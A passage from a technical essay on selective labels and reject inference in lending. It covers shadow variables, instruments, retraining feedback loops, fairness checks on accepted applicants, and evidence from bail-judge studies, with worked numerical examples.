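| 0.0 | Square | 0.0503 | 0.0000 | 79,883 |

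A usable shadow variable must contribute much more to predicting default than to predicting acceptance. As alignment falls from 1 to 0.5, the plain value's contribution to predicting default falls to less than a third, but its contribution to predicting acceptance falls in proportion, so the ratio of the two stays near 1.3. Partial misalignment therefore doesn't help the lender. Using a different formula for the acceptance probability changed the ratio to 0.56, but raising the acceptance rate from 50% to 84% hardly affected it.

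The ratio jumps at an alignment of 0.5 because the better predictor of default changes there from the plain value to its square. Bücker acknowledges this and sees it as the point of the experiment, since a characteristic is usable only in a form that the scorecard cannot represent. But the scorecard uses the plain value at every alignment above zero, so an analyst who wanted to use the square would have to keep the plain value in the acceptance equation. Applicants with the same plain value also have the same square, so the analyst could not compare applicants who differ only in the square, and the result would depend on the assumed shape of the equations. The characteristic itself is a valid shadow variable only at an alignment of zero.

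### The same problem for instruments

Bücker's propositions concern only shadow variables, but a mirror-image argument applies to Heckman's instruments. An instrument Z has no effect on default among applicants with the same X, so P(Y = 1 | X, Z) = P(Y = 1 | X), and adding Z to X doesn't change the best prediction. If a rule accepts applicants according to this prediction, Z doesn't affect acceptance among those with the same X, so the lender can't use it as an instrument. This holds with or without a hard cut-off.

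Human decisions, by contrast, vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicant. If the lender in the two-officer example replaces both officers with one accurate model, the lottery between them no longer affects who is accepted, even if the officer's name is among the model's inputs. Howe advises machine-learning researchers to look for instruments in how their data came about, such as the site, sensor or batch a record came from. These variables can work as instruments because they affect which records exist for reasons other than the predicted outcome, and an accurate prediction rule removes such influences.

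The argument assumes a perfect predictor, however, and real scores fall short of that.

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study simple scores that group different applicants into cells and give everyone in a cell its average value. They prove that such a score can become more accurate by using membership of a disadvantaged group, even if membership has no effect on the true outcome, because membership carries information about details the score left out. A simple model can give weight to an instrument for the same reason.

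Suppose a score records only that an applicant has a low income. Among these applicants, those with very low incomes default at 30% and those with fairly low incomes at 10%. The North branch has 300 applicants with very low incomes and 100 with fairly low incomes, and the South branch has 100 and 300. A score that includes the branch predicts 25% for the North and 15% for the South, so with a cut-off at 20% the lender accepts only South applicants. Given exact income, the branch affects acceptance but not default. An analyst who has exact incomes could therefore use the branch as an instrument and learn from the South's loans how people with very low incomes repay. But the 100 North applicants with fairly low incomes get no loan because of who else applied there, an inequity of the kind Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe.

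This works only if the instrument is related to the characteristics the score leaves out. A lottery is unrelated to all of them, so it cannot improve even a crude score.

A model trained on a finite number of loans will give an irrelevant variable Z a small weight by chance. Suppose a lender trains on 10,000 loans, of which 10% defaulted, and Z divides them into two equal groups. The groups' default rates will typically differ by about 0.6 percentage points by chance. If 5% of applicants lie within each percentage point of predicted risk near the cut-off, a model that reproduces this difference will accept one group at a rate about 3 percentage points higher than the other.

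Among 10,000 new applicants, half of whom the lender accepts, such a gap is about three times its standard error. The accidental weight therefore acts as a weak lottery, and it would be a stronger instrument if the lender applied the same model to many more people. But it provides outcomes only for applicants very close to the cut-off, whose risk the lender could estimate most safely from its existing loans. Many lenders also remove the accidental weight entirely by dropping variables with small weights before they use a model.

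The most serious departure occurs when a lender trains its first model on loans that its staff approved. In the two-officer example, the strict officer's 200 loans defaulted at 13% and the lenient officer's 300 at 21%, although the lottery gave both officers applicants with a true default rate of 25%. In Heckman's terms, the officer affects the inverse Mills ratio, which affects the average outcome among accepted applicants. A model that uses the officer as an input will therefore predict 13% for the strict officer's applicants and 21% for the lenient officer's.

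With a cut-off at 20%, the model accepts all the strict officer's applicants and none of the lenient officer's. The officers accepted 50% and 75%, so the instrument still affects acceptance, but in the opposite direction. The lender expects 52 defaults among the strict officer's 400 applicants and gets 100. If the lottery continued, those 400 loans would show the true default rate, because the model accepted everyone in the group. Few lenders would leave an officer's name in a model that replaces officers, but a branch or sales channel with its own approval habits could have the same effect.

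The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) equates Heckman's selection bias with collider bias, in which two unrelated causes appear related when an analyst looks only at cases that share a common effect. Here the causes are the officer and the applicant's unrecorded qualities, and the common effect is acceptance. The book notes that such relationships can still be useful for prediction. In the example, held-out loans from the strict officer would default at 13%, so keeping the officer in the model would improve its test results on accepted loans.

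Rambachan and Roth (2019) find the same reversal with discrimination in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. If a hiring manager sets a higher bar for Black applicants and also judges them on information missing from the records, those who get the job are better than their records suggest. A model trained on the people hired then overestimates how productive Black applicants would be, and the overestimate grows with the manager's bias.

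Rambachan and Roth illustrate the result with records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. Police who are biased against a group search more of its members, so a smaller share of those searches finds anything, and the model estimates a lower risk for the group. Rambachan and Roth treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as information the model lacked, then discarded some searches to simulate different degrees of police bias. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, the model placed fewer of them in the riskier half. They discarded searches using thresholds of the kind their theory assumes, so the exercise shows that the reversal can appear with real characteristics, but not that the officers decided this way.

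The direction of the bias depends on how the lender fills in missing outcomes. Rambachan and Roth show that a model inherits the old bias if it predicts the earlier decision, or if the analyst sets missing outcomes to zero, meaning no productivity in the hiring example. Counting every rejected applicant as a defaulter is the equivalent in lending. In the two-officer example, the default rates would then be 56.5% for the strict officer's applicants and 41% for the lenient officer's, and the model would favour the lenient officer's group as before.

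Neither direction is correct, but the reversal occurs only if the earlier decisions used unrecorded information about risk. If the lender instead always followed a learned rule, the old instrument has no effect on the accepted loans' average outcomes.

### Where a usable variable could still come from

Bücker names three gaps between the score and the analyst's question where a shadow variable might exist. Each gap could also supply an instrument, though Bücker does not discuss this.

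If the youngest and oldest applicants default most often, a scorecard limited to straight-line effects may find no slope in age and ignore it. Age then predicts default without affecting acceptance. In a simulation of this kind, the square of a characteristic contributed 0.118 to predicting default and almost nothing to predicting acceptance. When the scorecard could represent the true relationship, the square contributed 0.064 to each.

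Decision trees and neural networks can represent curves, thresholds and interactions, so this gap shrinks as lenders adopt more flexible models. What remains is also hard to find, because the lender would need a more accurate description of how the characteristic affects default than its own model provides. Bücker leaves open whether this circularity is why reject inference still has no shadow-variable solution.

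The scorecard may predict a different outcome from the one the analyst studies, such as default within 12 months instead of losses over five years. An applicant's plan to retire in three years might matter only for the longer period, so the score would ignore it, and it could serve as a shadow variable. An instrument would instead need to predict the scorecard's outcome but not the analyst's. For example, people who pay by hand instead of by direct debit may miss more payments without causing larger eventual losses. A score trained on missed payments would count this against them, so paying by hand would affect acceptance but not losses.

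The lender fitted the score to past applicants, and the characteristics that predict default may have changed since. Working in an industry that has only recently begun to decline could predict default now but have no weight in the score. Conversely, distance from a branch may have predicted default when customers repaid in cash, and an old score may still penalise it after payments have moved online. Distance then affects acceptance but no longer affects repayment, so it is an instrument until the lender updates the model.

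A lender can inspect a learned rule to see whether the score uses a characteristic, which it could never do with an officer's judgement. To use the characteristic as a shadow variable, the lender must still argue that staff overrides did not respond to it, or to anything related to it among applicants with the same outcome. Bücker notes that overrides never help find a shadow variable, since they give characteristics another way to affect acceptance. They can help find an instrument if the reason for the override has nothing to do with risk, for instance if a lender stops lending in a region because its licence there has lapsed.

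Bücker's propositions cover only the score's inputs, so the lender can also look for information the score does not use. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) uses language models to turn records such as customer conversations into measurements that can act as shadow variables. These measurements need not predict the outcome well, because the method produces a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. In partly simulated experiments with real customer-service dialogues, the ranges were about 89% narrower than those without the measurements.

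If the lender's rule makes every decision and the analyst has all its inputs, such a measurement automatically satisfies the exclusion restriction, but it doesn't help. Where accepted and rejected applicants overlap, outcomes are missing at random (MAR) and the lender doesn't need the measurement. Beyond a hard cut-off, there are no accepted applicants to calibrate it on. It could help where staff made some of the decisions using information of their own, provided that it doesn't reflect the same information. A conversation with the officer who decided on the loan would probably fail that condition.

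## Retraining a model on the applicants it accepted

Heckman's model describes one round of selection, in which someone decides whom to accept, the outcomes come in, and an analyst estimates the outcome equation. A lender with a learned acceptance rule repeats this process. It trains a model, uses it to choose borrowers, observes who repays, and trains the next model on those loans. Errors in one model therefore affect which outcomes the next one can learn from.

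### The same lender over several rounds

The lender had 600 high-income and 400 low-income applicants, and its loan officer interviewed the low-income ones. It now replaces the officer with a model that uses only income and accepts anyone with a predicted default risk below 15%. A similar group of 1,000 people applies in each round, and the lender trains each new model on all the loans made so far.

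| Round | Who decides | Low-income loans | Defaults among them | Predicted risk for the band after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer | 200 | 26 (13%) | 13% |
| 2 | First model | 400 | 100 (25%) | 21% |
| 3 | Second model | 0 | Unknown | 21% |
| 4 | Third model | 0 | Unknown | 21% |

As in the first section, the model trained on the officer's loans accepts the whole low-income band, and 25% of the borrowers default. The file then holds 126 defaults among 600 low-income loans, or 21%, and a second model, trained on this file, rejects everyone in the band. The lender makes no more low-income loans, so its estimate stays at 21% although the true rate is 25%.

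Given the cut-off, rejecting the whole low-income band is better than accepting all of it. But 200 of the 400 applicants in the band have a steady employer, and only 10% of those 200 would default. The officer accepted 180 of the 200 in the first round, and from the third round the lender accepts none. Retraining cannot reverse this, because the file has no column that distinguishes them from the other 200.

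The lender might instead train each model on only the two latest rounds, so that it reflects current conditions. By round 5, the training data contains no low-income loans. Income is the same for every borrower in it, so the model can only predict 5% for everyone. It accepts the low-income band again, and another 100 borrowers default. The next two models reject the band, but the one after that is again trained without low-income loans and accepts it, so the lender repeats the mistake every third round.

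### Why pessimistic errors last longer

Suppose the default rate of the whole low-income band falls to 12% after round 3, perhaps because a large employer opens nearby. Lending to the band would now be profitable, but the lender has no new loans there to learn this from, and a model trained on all past loans still predicts 21%. If the default rate of high-income applicants rose from 5% to 20% instead, the lender would see 120 defaults among them in the next round where it expected 30. As D'Amour noticed at the microlender, a lender's files can show that it has been too generous but not that it has been too strict, so retraining corrects only predictions that were too optimistic.

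This asymmetry turns bad luck into a lasting bias. Suppose a lender starts by making 100 loans to each of 200 kinds of applicant, and stops lending to any kind once more than 15% of the loans to it have defaulted. Half the kinds are good, with a true default rate of 12%, and half are bad, with a rate of 18%. After the first round, the lender will on average have dropped 14 of the 100 good kinds and kept 26 of the 100 bad ones. As it lends more to those 26, their recorded default rates move towards 18%, and it eventually drops them all. The 14 good kinds stay excluded, and a run of defaults may exclude others. Nearly all the lender's remaining mistakes are then rejections of people it should have accepted.

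Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studies the simplest form of the lender's dilemma, in which all applicants look alike. The decision-maker has to weigh the losses from learning how applicants turn out against the later benefit of knowing.

### When a strict cut-off cannot correct itself

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that the problem can persist however much data the lender collects. The paper measures a lending rule by its profit. A repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default loses c, and a rejection earns nothing, so a loan is worth making when the chance of repayment is above c.

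Suppose the lender's first rule rejects some applicants who would be profitable. None of them received loans, so a new model that keeps rejecting them earns exactly as much on the past loans as one that would accept them. Training for profit on those loans therefore gives the lender no reason to prefer the better model.

A second result covers repeated retraining. Kilbertus and colleagues call an update "non-exploring" if the new rule accepts nobody whom the old rule rejected. If the first rule is stricter than the best one, and the update in round t is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δₜ, then the probability that the lender has still not found the best rule is more than 1 − Σδₜ. With ten updates, each with at most a 1% chance of accepting anyone the previous rule rejected, that probability is above 90%.

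Learning algorithms that adjust their predictions only after making mistakes on the training data are non-exploring once they make no more mistakes. A lender is unlikely to meet this condition, because real loan files contain defaults that no model predicts. A logistic regression can also extend its trend below the old cut-off and readmit people there. The theorem therefore shows only that a lender can remain stuck.

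Extrapolation can also cause errors, as a simulation by Kilbertus and colleagues shows. They used the distribution of US credit scores, from 300 to 820, in a population that was 80% white and 20% Black. A new bank first lent only to people above a starting cut-off, then fitted a logistic regression to the repayment data and accepted anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was above 70%. Starting cut-offs of 650 or more led to essentially useless rules, however much data the bank collected. A likely reason is that nearly everyone with a high score repays, so their loans provide little information about how repayment falls at lower scores. Lower starting cut-offs could produce rules close to the best one.

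The rules that resulted from strict starting cut-offs gave Black and white applicants similar acceptance rates. This is weak evidence of fairness, because a rule that accepts everyone or no one also gives both groups equal rates.

Kilbertus and colleagues recommend a rule that gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance, π(x), which restores overlap. The lender can then weight each loan by 1/π(x) and, in principle, find the best rule from its own data. The simulations in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) randomize approvals only for applicants between clear acceptance and clear rejection.

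### As far as possible from the right model

Valdrighi and colleagues construct a small example in which retraining leads to the worst model available. Their paper is about performative prediction, in which a model changes the population it predicts, for instance when a loan improves the borrower's credit score. In their retraining example, however, the population never changes.

Everyone in the population would repay. Nine-tenths of people have the characteristic x = −1 and one-tenth have x = 1. The model predicts that a person will repay with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and training can set θ anywhere from 0 to B. The lender accepts everyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

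Training minimises the log loss, which penalises a prediction more heavily the less probability it gave to what happened. If the lender saw all the outcomes, the average loss would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

This increases with θ over the whole permitted range, so the best choice is θ = 0. The model then predicts 50% for everyone, and the lender accepts them all.

A lender that starts with any θ above zero accepts only the people with x = 1. They all repay, and the loss on their loans, log(1 + e^(−θ)), keeps falling as θ rises, so retraining moves θ to B. If B is 5, the model predicts a 99.3% chance of repayment for the accepted tenth and 0.7% for the other nine-tenths, although all of them would repay. This model's loss is lower than the right model's on accepted loans (0.007 against 0.693) but higher over the whole population (4.5 against 0.693).

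The example is artificial because the model has no constant term, so it cannot predict that both groups will repay. With a constant term, it could, but the accepted loans would then determine only the prediction for x = 1 and allow any prediction for x = −1.

### Retraining for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that includes rejected applicants in training without claiming to know their outcomes:

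1. Assume a limit on how fast the chance of repayment can change between people with similar characteristics.
2. Use the repayment rates of everyone whom any past model accepted, together with this limit, to work out the lowest and highest chance of repayment that each rejected applicant could have.
3. Train the next model on the actual outcomes of accepted applicants and, for rejected ones, on the worst expected loss that their range allows.
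4. Use the new model to make decisions, add the new loans to the file, and repeat.

For example, suppose 15% of borrowers just above the cut-off default, and the default rate can change by at most 5 percentage points for every 10 points of credit score. An applicant 20 points below the cut-off then has a default risk between 5% and 25%, and one 60 points below has a risk between 0% and 45%. The expected loss is linear in the chance of repayment, so the worst case always lies at one end of the range, which makes the third step easy to compute. The method uses a smooth formula that gives a value slightly higher than this worst case.

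Valdrighi and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between each retrained model and the model that training on all the outcomes would give. For logistic regression, the bound is proportional to the average width of the ranges, counting accepted applicants as zero. A lender that rejects few people, or has at some point accepted people similar to those it now rejects, is therefore guaranteed a closer model. If the population does not react too strongly to the model, the distance stays bounded however many times the lender retrains.

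A simulation tested the method on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. Credit scores rose or fell after each round according to the applicant's chance of repayment and the model's prediction, and the training objective penalised differences between Black and white applicants' average model scores. Of the methods compared, this one came closest to the model that a lender with all the outcomes would have reached. The ranges for rejected applicants narrowed to a width of about 8 percentage points, running from 16% to 24% on average. Training only on accepted loans did worse, and a technique that also reused data from earlier rounds gave almost the same results as training only on accepted loans. A doubly robust estimator diverged, probably because it requires overlap between accepted and rejected applicants and the cut-off left none.

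These results depend on the limit in the first step, whose true value was known in the simulation. When the researchers set it 50% too high or too low, the model's loss did not change, but its distance from the target, 0.212 with the correct limit, ranged from 0.159 to 0.282. The low value gave the closest model because it narrowed the ranges, but ranges that are too narrow may not contain the true values. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a lender with a hard cut-off cannot learn the limit from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment they estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random. Their simulated applicants differed only in credit score and group. Judging which applicants are similar is much harder in a real file with hundreds of characteristics.

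### Performance figures that improve by themselves

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated the retraining cycle with three data sets: credit card customers in Taiwan, loans from the Chinese platform PPDai, and LendingClub loans from 2017. A simulated bank started with the outcomes of a random sample of between 6,000 and 60,000 people. In each later round it drew new applicants at random, accepted those its model predicted would repay, added their outcomes to the training data and retrained. For comparison, an "oracle" model was trained on the outcomes of everyone drawn. They used random forests and gradient boosting, both of which combine many decision trees.

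The oracle's figures hardly changed. In the bank's own file, the share of repayers the model identified rose clearly over time, and the share of its accepted applicants who repaid held steady or rose slightly. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct, fell in every case but one. Scarone and Baeza-Yates warn that an outside observer would conclude from the first two figures that the system was improving, and could blame the fall in accuracy on a change in the market.

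They attribute the pattern to how the training data grows. After the first sample, the bank adds only people it expected to repay, so the number of people it expected to default stays the same. The example below shows this effect when the model doesn't change. The bank starts with 1,000 people whose outcomes it knows, then accepts another 850 who repay at the same rate as those the model approved before.

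| | First file | After 850 more loans |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to repay, and repaid | 700 | 1,400 |
| Expected to repay, but defaulted | 150 | 300 |
| Expected to default, but repaid | 50 | 50 |
| Expected to default, and defaulted | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 81% |
| Repayers identified | 93% | 97% |
| Defaulters identified | 40% | 25% |

Accuracy rises here because 82% of the new loans are repaid, while the model's accuracy on the first file was 80%. If fewer than 80% had been repaid, accuracy would have fallen. Neither result would reflect a change in the model, so figures from such a file can't show whether retraining has made it better or worse. To find out, the lender needs outcomes from a sample of all applicants.

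Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, added reject inference to the cycle and tested several methods on the same three data sources, again with two kinds of machine learning. Accuracy improved while recall collapsed, meaning the models caught fewer and fewer of the defaulters. A lender that tracked accuracy would believe its system was improving while it was losing the ability to screen out bad loans.

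The researchers then let the lender approve a fraction of the applicants it would have rejected and observe the outcomes. Approving none of them gave the best accuracy, but approving some helped the model screen out defaulters. In their experiments, approving 2% to 5% was enough to reveal how severe the problem had become, at almost no cost.

That percentage depends on the lender's size. In the running example, 5% of the 400 rejected low-income applicants is 20 loans, and a default rate of 25% measured on 20 loans has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The percentage also depends on the risk of the rejected applicants, which was probably lower than usual in these experiments. Public loan files contain only accepted applicants, so the borrowers rejected in the simulations had already passed one screening.

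The LendingClub results need particular caution. The 2025 models reached 97% accuracy on these loans, compared with about 80% on the other two data sets. Mansouri, who used the same company's files, left out the pricing and repayment fields that exist only for funded loans. Scarone and Baeza-Yates selected the 50 fields most strongly correlated with default, and these may have included some that the company recorded after making the loan. This could also explain why the one case in which accuracy did not fall came from LendingClub.

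Bücker cites the 2026 study as recent evidence that reject inference may not provide its promised benefits. This is separate from Bücker's own objection about weak shadow variables.

### Groups with few past approvals

When a model overestimates how likely applicants are to repay, the lender loses money and some borrowers take on debts they can't repay. When it underestimates this, the lender rejects applicants who would have repaid, and these applicants are more likely to belong to groups that the lender has rarely accepted, even if the lender applies the same rule to everyone.

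The rule that drops a kind of applicant once more than 15% of its loans have defaulted can exclude a group whose true default rate is only 12%. If the lender has made 1,000 loans to the group, the chance that its recorded default rate exceeds 15% is about 0.2%. With 100 loans the chance is 14%, and with 25 loans it is 35%. An equally creditworthy group is therefore far more likely to lose access to credit if it has few past loans, and once the lender stops lending to it, the lender will never collect enough repayment data to correct the mistake.

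Kilbertus and colleagues describe the extreme case in which a racist first policy rejects an entire demographic group. The lender then collects no data on the group, so there is no guarantee that a later model will extrapolate to it correctly. The lender could keep rejecting the group or, as in the running example, make a burst of bad loans to it and then reject it.

One response is to give more weight to rejecting an applicant who would have repaid than to accepting one who defaults. In the 2025 study, Scarone and Baeza-Yates gave these rejections up to five times the weight and chose the cut-off that minimised the weighted total of errors. At the highest weight, the random forest for LendingClub accepted anyone with at least a 23% chance of repayment, compared with 49% at the most accurate cut-off. Accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.1%. It would probably fall further for a less accurate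 model, with more applicants near the cut-off. A lower cut-off also lets the lender see more applicants' outcomes, but not those of applicants still below it.

### Fairness measured on accepted applicants

Laws and company policies may require a lender to check whether its decisions treat groups equally. Some checks need no repayment data. Demographic parity, for instance, compares only the groups' acceptance rates. Others depend on which applicants would have repaid, and their results can be badly misleading if the lender uses only its accepted loans.

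Equality of opportunity is the clearest example of a fairness measure that can't be checked on accepted applicants alone. It holds if applicants who would repay have the same chance of acceptance in every group. Suppose two groups each contain 100 such applicants, and the lender accepts 80 from group A and 30 from group B. The true gap is 50 percentage points, but among accepted applicants the acceptance rate is 100% in both groups, so the measured gap is zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that the gap measured this way is always zero, whatever the lender does. The paper also proves that a gap of zero among accepted applicants does not guarantee equality in the population for two other measures, one comparing the groups' repayment rates and the other comparing how often decisions in each group are right.

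A lender can instead fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, but this introduces a bias of its own. For the difference in repayment rates between groups 1 and 0, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is a group's rejection rate and ε is the amount by which the model overestimates repayment among the group's rejected applicants. Suppose 80% of both groups would repay, and the model underestimates repayment among rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both. If the lender rejects 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, the measured gap is 0.2 × (−0.1) − 0.6 × (−0.1) = 0.04. Group 0 looks 4 points less likely to repay, although the groups are identical and the model treats their rejected applicants equally badly. A lender could also close the measured gap by changing whom it rejects, without making the true gap any smaller.

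Wei notes that Kallus and Zhou had earlier described this "residual unfairness" in supposedly fair rules learned from censored data. Valdrighi and colleagues address it with the SELLF algorithm, which learns by trial and error from rewards for its decisions. SELLF fills in missing outcomes and penalises both the resulting gap and rules that make accepted and rejected applicants too different, because its predictions for rejected applicants are then unreliable.

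In their lending simulation, applicants had a credit score from 1 to 10, which rose by one if they repaid a loan and fell by one if they defaulted. The gap in the table is the difference between two groups' chances of getting a loan, counting only applicants who would repay.

| Method | Gap | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising reward only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Three fairness methods that use accepted applicants only | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
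| A fairness method that sees all outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

The three fairness methods that used only accepted applicants behaved much like the method that ignored fairness, because the gap they were designed to reduce was already zero by their own measure. SELLF nearly eliminated the true gap, but its reward was 23% lower than that of the method that maximised reward.

SELLF's advantage was smaller in two other simulations, which used different fairness measures. With data on criminal defendants, its gap was 0.05, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for the methods that used accepted cases only. In school admissions its gap was 0.12, compared with 0.14 to 0.18, and the method that used all outcomes did no better than SELLF. The theory behind SELLF assumes that every kind of applicant it rejects had some chance of acceptance under an earlier version of the rule. A variant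 violated this assumption by rejecting everyone with less than a 25% chance of acceptance, but still kept the gap in the lending simulation to 0.05, with a reward of 1,326. However, it still decided by chance for everyone above that level, unlike a lender with a single hard cut-off.

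## Outcomes from outside the model: differing officers, moved cut-offs and random approvals

If a lender applies a fixed cut-off to an accurate score, it has no instrument, and retraining on the resulting loans does not show how rejected applicants would have repaid. Those outcomes have to come from decisions that the score did not determine, which can arise when officers disagree about similar applicants, or when the lender moves its cut-off or approves some applicants at random. The best evidence on disagreement comes from bail courts, where cases are assigned to judges more or less at random and some judges release far more defendants than others.

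### Contraction: tightening the most lenient judge's decisions

Lakkaraju and colleagues, who named the selective labels problem, also proposed a way to compare a model with human deciders without guessing any missing outcome. They call it contraction:

1. Take all the cases that the lottery gave to the most lenient decider.
2. Rank the people this decider accepted by the model's predicted risk.
3. Reject the riskiest of them until the acceptance rate matches that of a stricter decider.
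4. Compare the number of bad outcomes that remain, as a share of all cases, with the stricter decider's number.

In the two-officer example, the lenient officer accepted 300 of 400 applicants, of whom 63 defaulted, and the strict one accepted 200 of 400, of whom 26 defaulted. Suppose a new model ranks the lenient officer's 300 borrowers, and the 100 it rates riskiest include 43 of the 63 defaulters. Removing those 100 leaves 200 loans with 20 defaults, six fewer than the strict officer had at the same acceptance rate. The lender has seen the outcome of every loan in this comparison.

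The lender, though, has tested the model only on the applicants left after the lenient officer turned away 100 people. On its own, the model might have included 30 of those 100 among the 200 it accepted. If those 30 defaulted at 37%, like the others the officer rejected, they would add about 11 defaults to roughly 17 among the other 170, and the model would do worse than the strict officer. Contraction is therefore most reliable when the model would reject most of the people the lenient decider rejected. It also can't evaluate a rule that accepts more people than the lenient decider did, and it needs that decider to have handled many cases.

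### Bail decisions in New York City

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied the idea to 758,027 defendants in New York City. They trained a model made of many decision trees to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court. To have enough cases at each level of leniency, they sorted judges into five groups by release rate and contracted the caseload of the most lenient group. Among defendants whom lenient judges would release, the stricter judges had jailed people from across the range of predicted risk instead of just the riskiest, so a court following the model could have prevented more failures to appear with the same increase in jailing.

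The judges also released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1%. If the judges had seen something reassuring in court, these people should have done better than their records suggested, but 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model decides every case. Failures to appear fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing falls by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. These figures are less well supported than the contraction results because the model would release some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved.

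A judge may also have aims that the model doesn't include, such as preventing violence or keeping a parent at home, so disagreeing with the model isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers found reductions in other kinds of crime too, but they could not check every aim a judge might have.

### Learning a model from the disagreement

Contraction evaluates a finished model. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the decider's identity Z as an instrument to train one. In the notation used so far, their formula for the default rate among applicants with characteristics x is

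P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Cov(SY, Z | X = x) / Cov(S, Z | X = x).

With two officers, the estimate is the difference in defaults divided by the difference in acceptances. In the example, it is 37/100, or 37%, but the band's true default rate is 25%.

The formula fails because it requires the gap in leniency to be unrelated to the applicant's unrecorded risk. The gap was 5 percentage points among the steadily employed, of whom the lenient officer accepted 95% and the strict one 90%. It was 45 points among people without a steady employer, of whom they accepted 55% and 10%. The 100 extra loans therefore went mostly to riskier people and do not represent the band. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is right only when this requirement holds, and they consider the requirement too strong for most uses. When it doesn't hold, they compute a range of possible default rates and train the model against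 that range.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, instead estimated what a "supremely lenient" judge would have seen. If the lottery gave cases to a judge who released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No New York judge released everyone, but some released 85% or more, compared with 72% overall. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate against that judge's release rate, fitted a curve, and read off its value at a 100% release rate. They did the same for the relationship between misconduct and each recorded characteristic, which is enough to fit a linear model.

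The choice of extrapolation method matters more the further the curve has to be extended. A straight line through the two loan officers' default rates, 13% at an acceptance rate of 50% and 21% at 75%, gives 29% at 100%, while the earlier methods gave 25% and 32%. Extrapolations from an acceptance rate of 85% can differ much less, because at most 15% of the cases are unseen.

In New York, the correction reduced the linear model's mean squared error by about 12.5%. The researchers calculated this error from the same extrapolated quantities, so they didn't independently test the improvement on the people judges detained, although other ways of extrapolating gave similar results. The correction alone hardly changed the gap between Black and white defendants' risk scores at equal true risk, which was 2.5 percentage points in the conventional model. To remove the gap, the researchers also had to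 adjust the model's inputs.

Disagreement between decision-makers gives no outcomes for people whom all of them reject. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead look for similar cases that several decision-makers consistently reject, treat the missing outcomes as bad, and add them to the training data. A lender using this method takes its staff's shared opinion as fact, which is reasonable if that opinion comes from expertise but harmful if it comes from prejudice.

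### Checking the lottery and the officers

Everything above assumes that cases reach decision-makers by chance. A lender can check this by comparing the recorded characteristics of different officers' applicants. It should compare only officers who could have received the same applicant. In New York, defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random, but night-shift judges see different defendants from day-shift judges. If the applicants look similar, that supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because a manager could still route cases by something not in the records.

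Many uses of officers as instruments also assume, as the two-officer calculation did, that officers differ only in leniency. Suppose the lenient officer accepts more applicants overall but only 40% of the self-employed, while the strict one accepts 60% of them. Then the two disagree about who is a good risk, and the lenient officer's loans are no longer the strict officer's loans plus some others. A lender can check every recorded group for such reversals, but two officers could still disagree about applicants within a group.

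Arnold, Dobbie and Hull do not need this assumption, nor did they in their earlier paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. But differences in skill can still distort their curve. If some of the lenient officers in the example chose at random, the average default rate at 75% acceptance might be 23% instead of 21%, and the straight line would reach 33% at 100%. The problem shrinks as acceptance rates approach 100%, because an officer who accepts nearly everyone has little room to choose well or badly.

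### Comparing two ways of deciding

A lender can tell which of two rules is better without knowing the missing outcomes. An error here means accepting a defaulter or rejecting someone who would have repaid. R is the number of an officer's 400 applicants who would repay, which the lottery makes equal for both officers apart from chance.

- Strict officer: 26 + (R − 174) = R − 148 errors
- Lenient officer: 63 + (R − 237) = R − 174 errors

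The lender doesn't know R, but R cancels when the two officers' errors are compared, and the lenient officer makes 26 fewer. Whether fewer errors are better for the lender depends on what each error costs. Suppose a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $400, so the break-even default risk is 20%. The strict officer's loans then earn $7,000 and the lenient officer's lose $1,500.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues prove the general result in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They apply it to decisions that law or policy requires a human to make, so an experiment could not let an algorithm decide alone. Their design randomises only whether the human sees the algorithm's recommendation. In a trial with a bail risk score, seeing the recommendation did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate.

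A lender can apply the same logic by running its old and new models side by side and assigning applicants between them at random, which recreates the disagreement between officers. The lender can then observe outcomes for applicants whom at least one of the models accepts. If both models were trained on the same accepted loans, they may well reject the same people.

### What a cut-off reveals about itself

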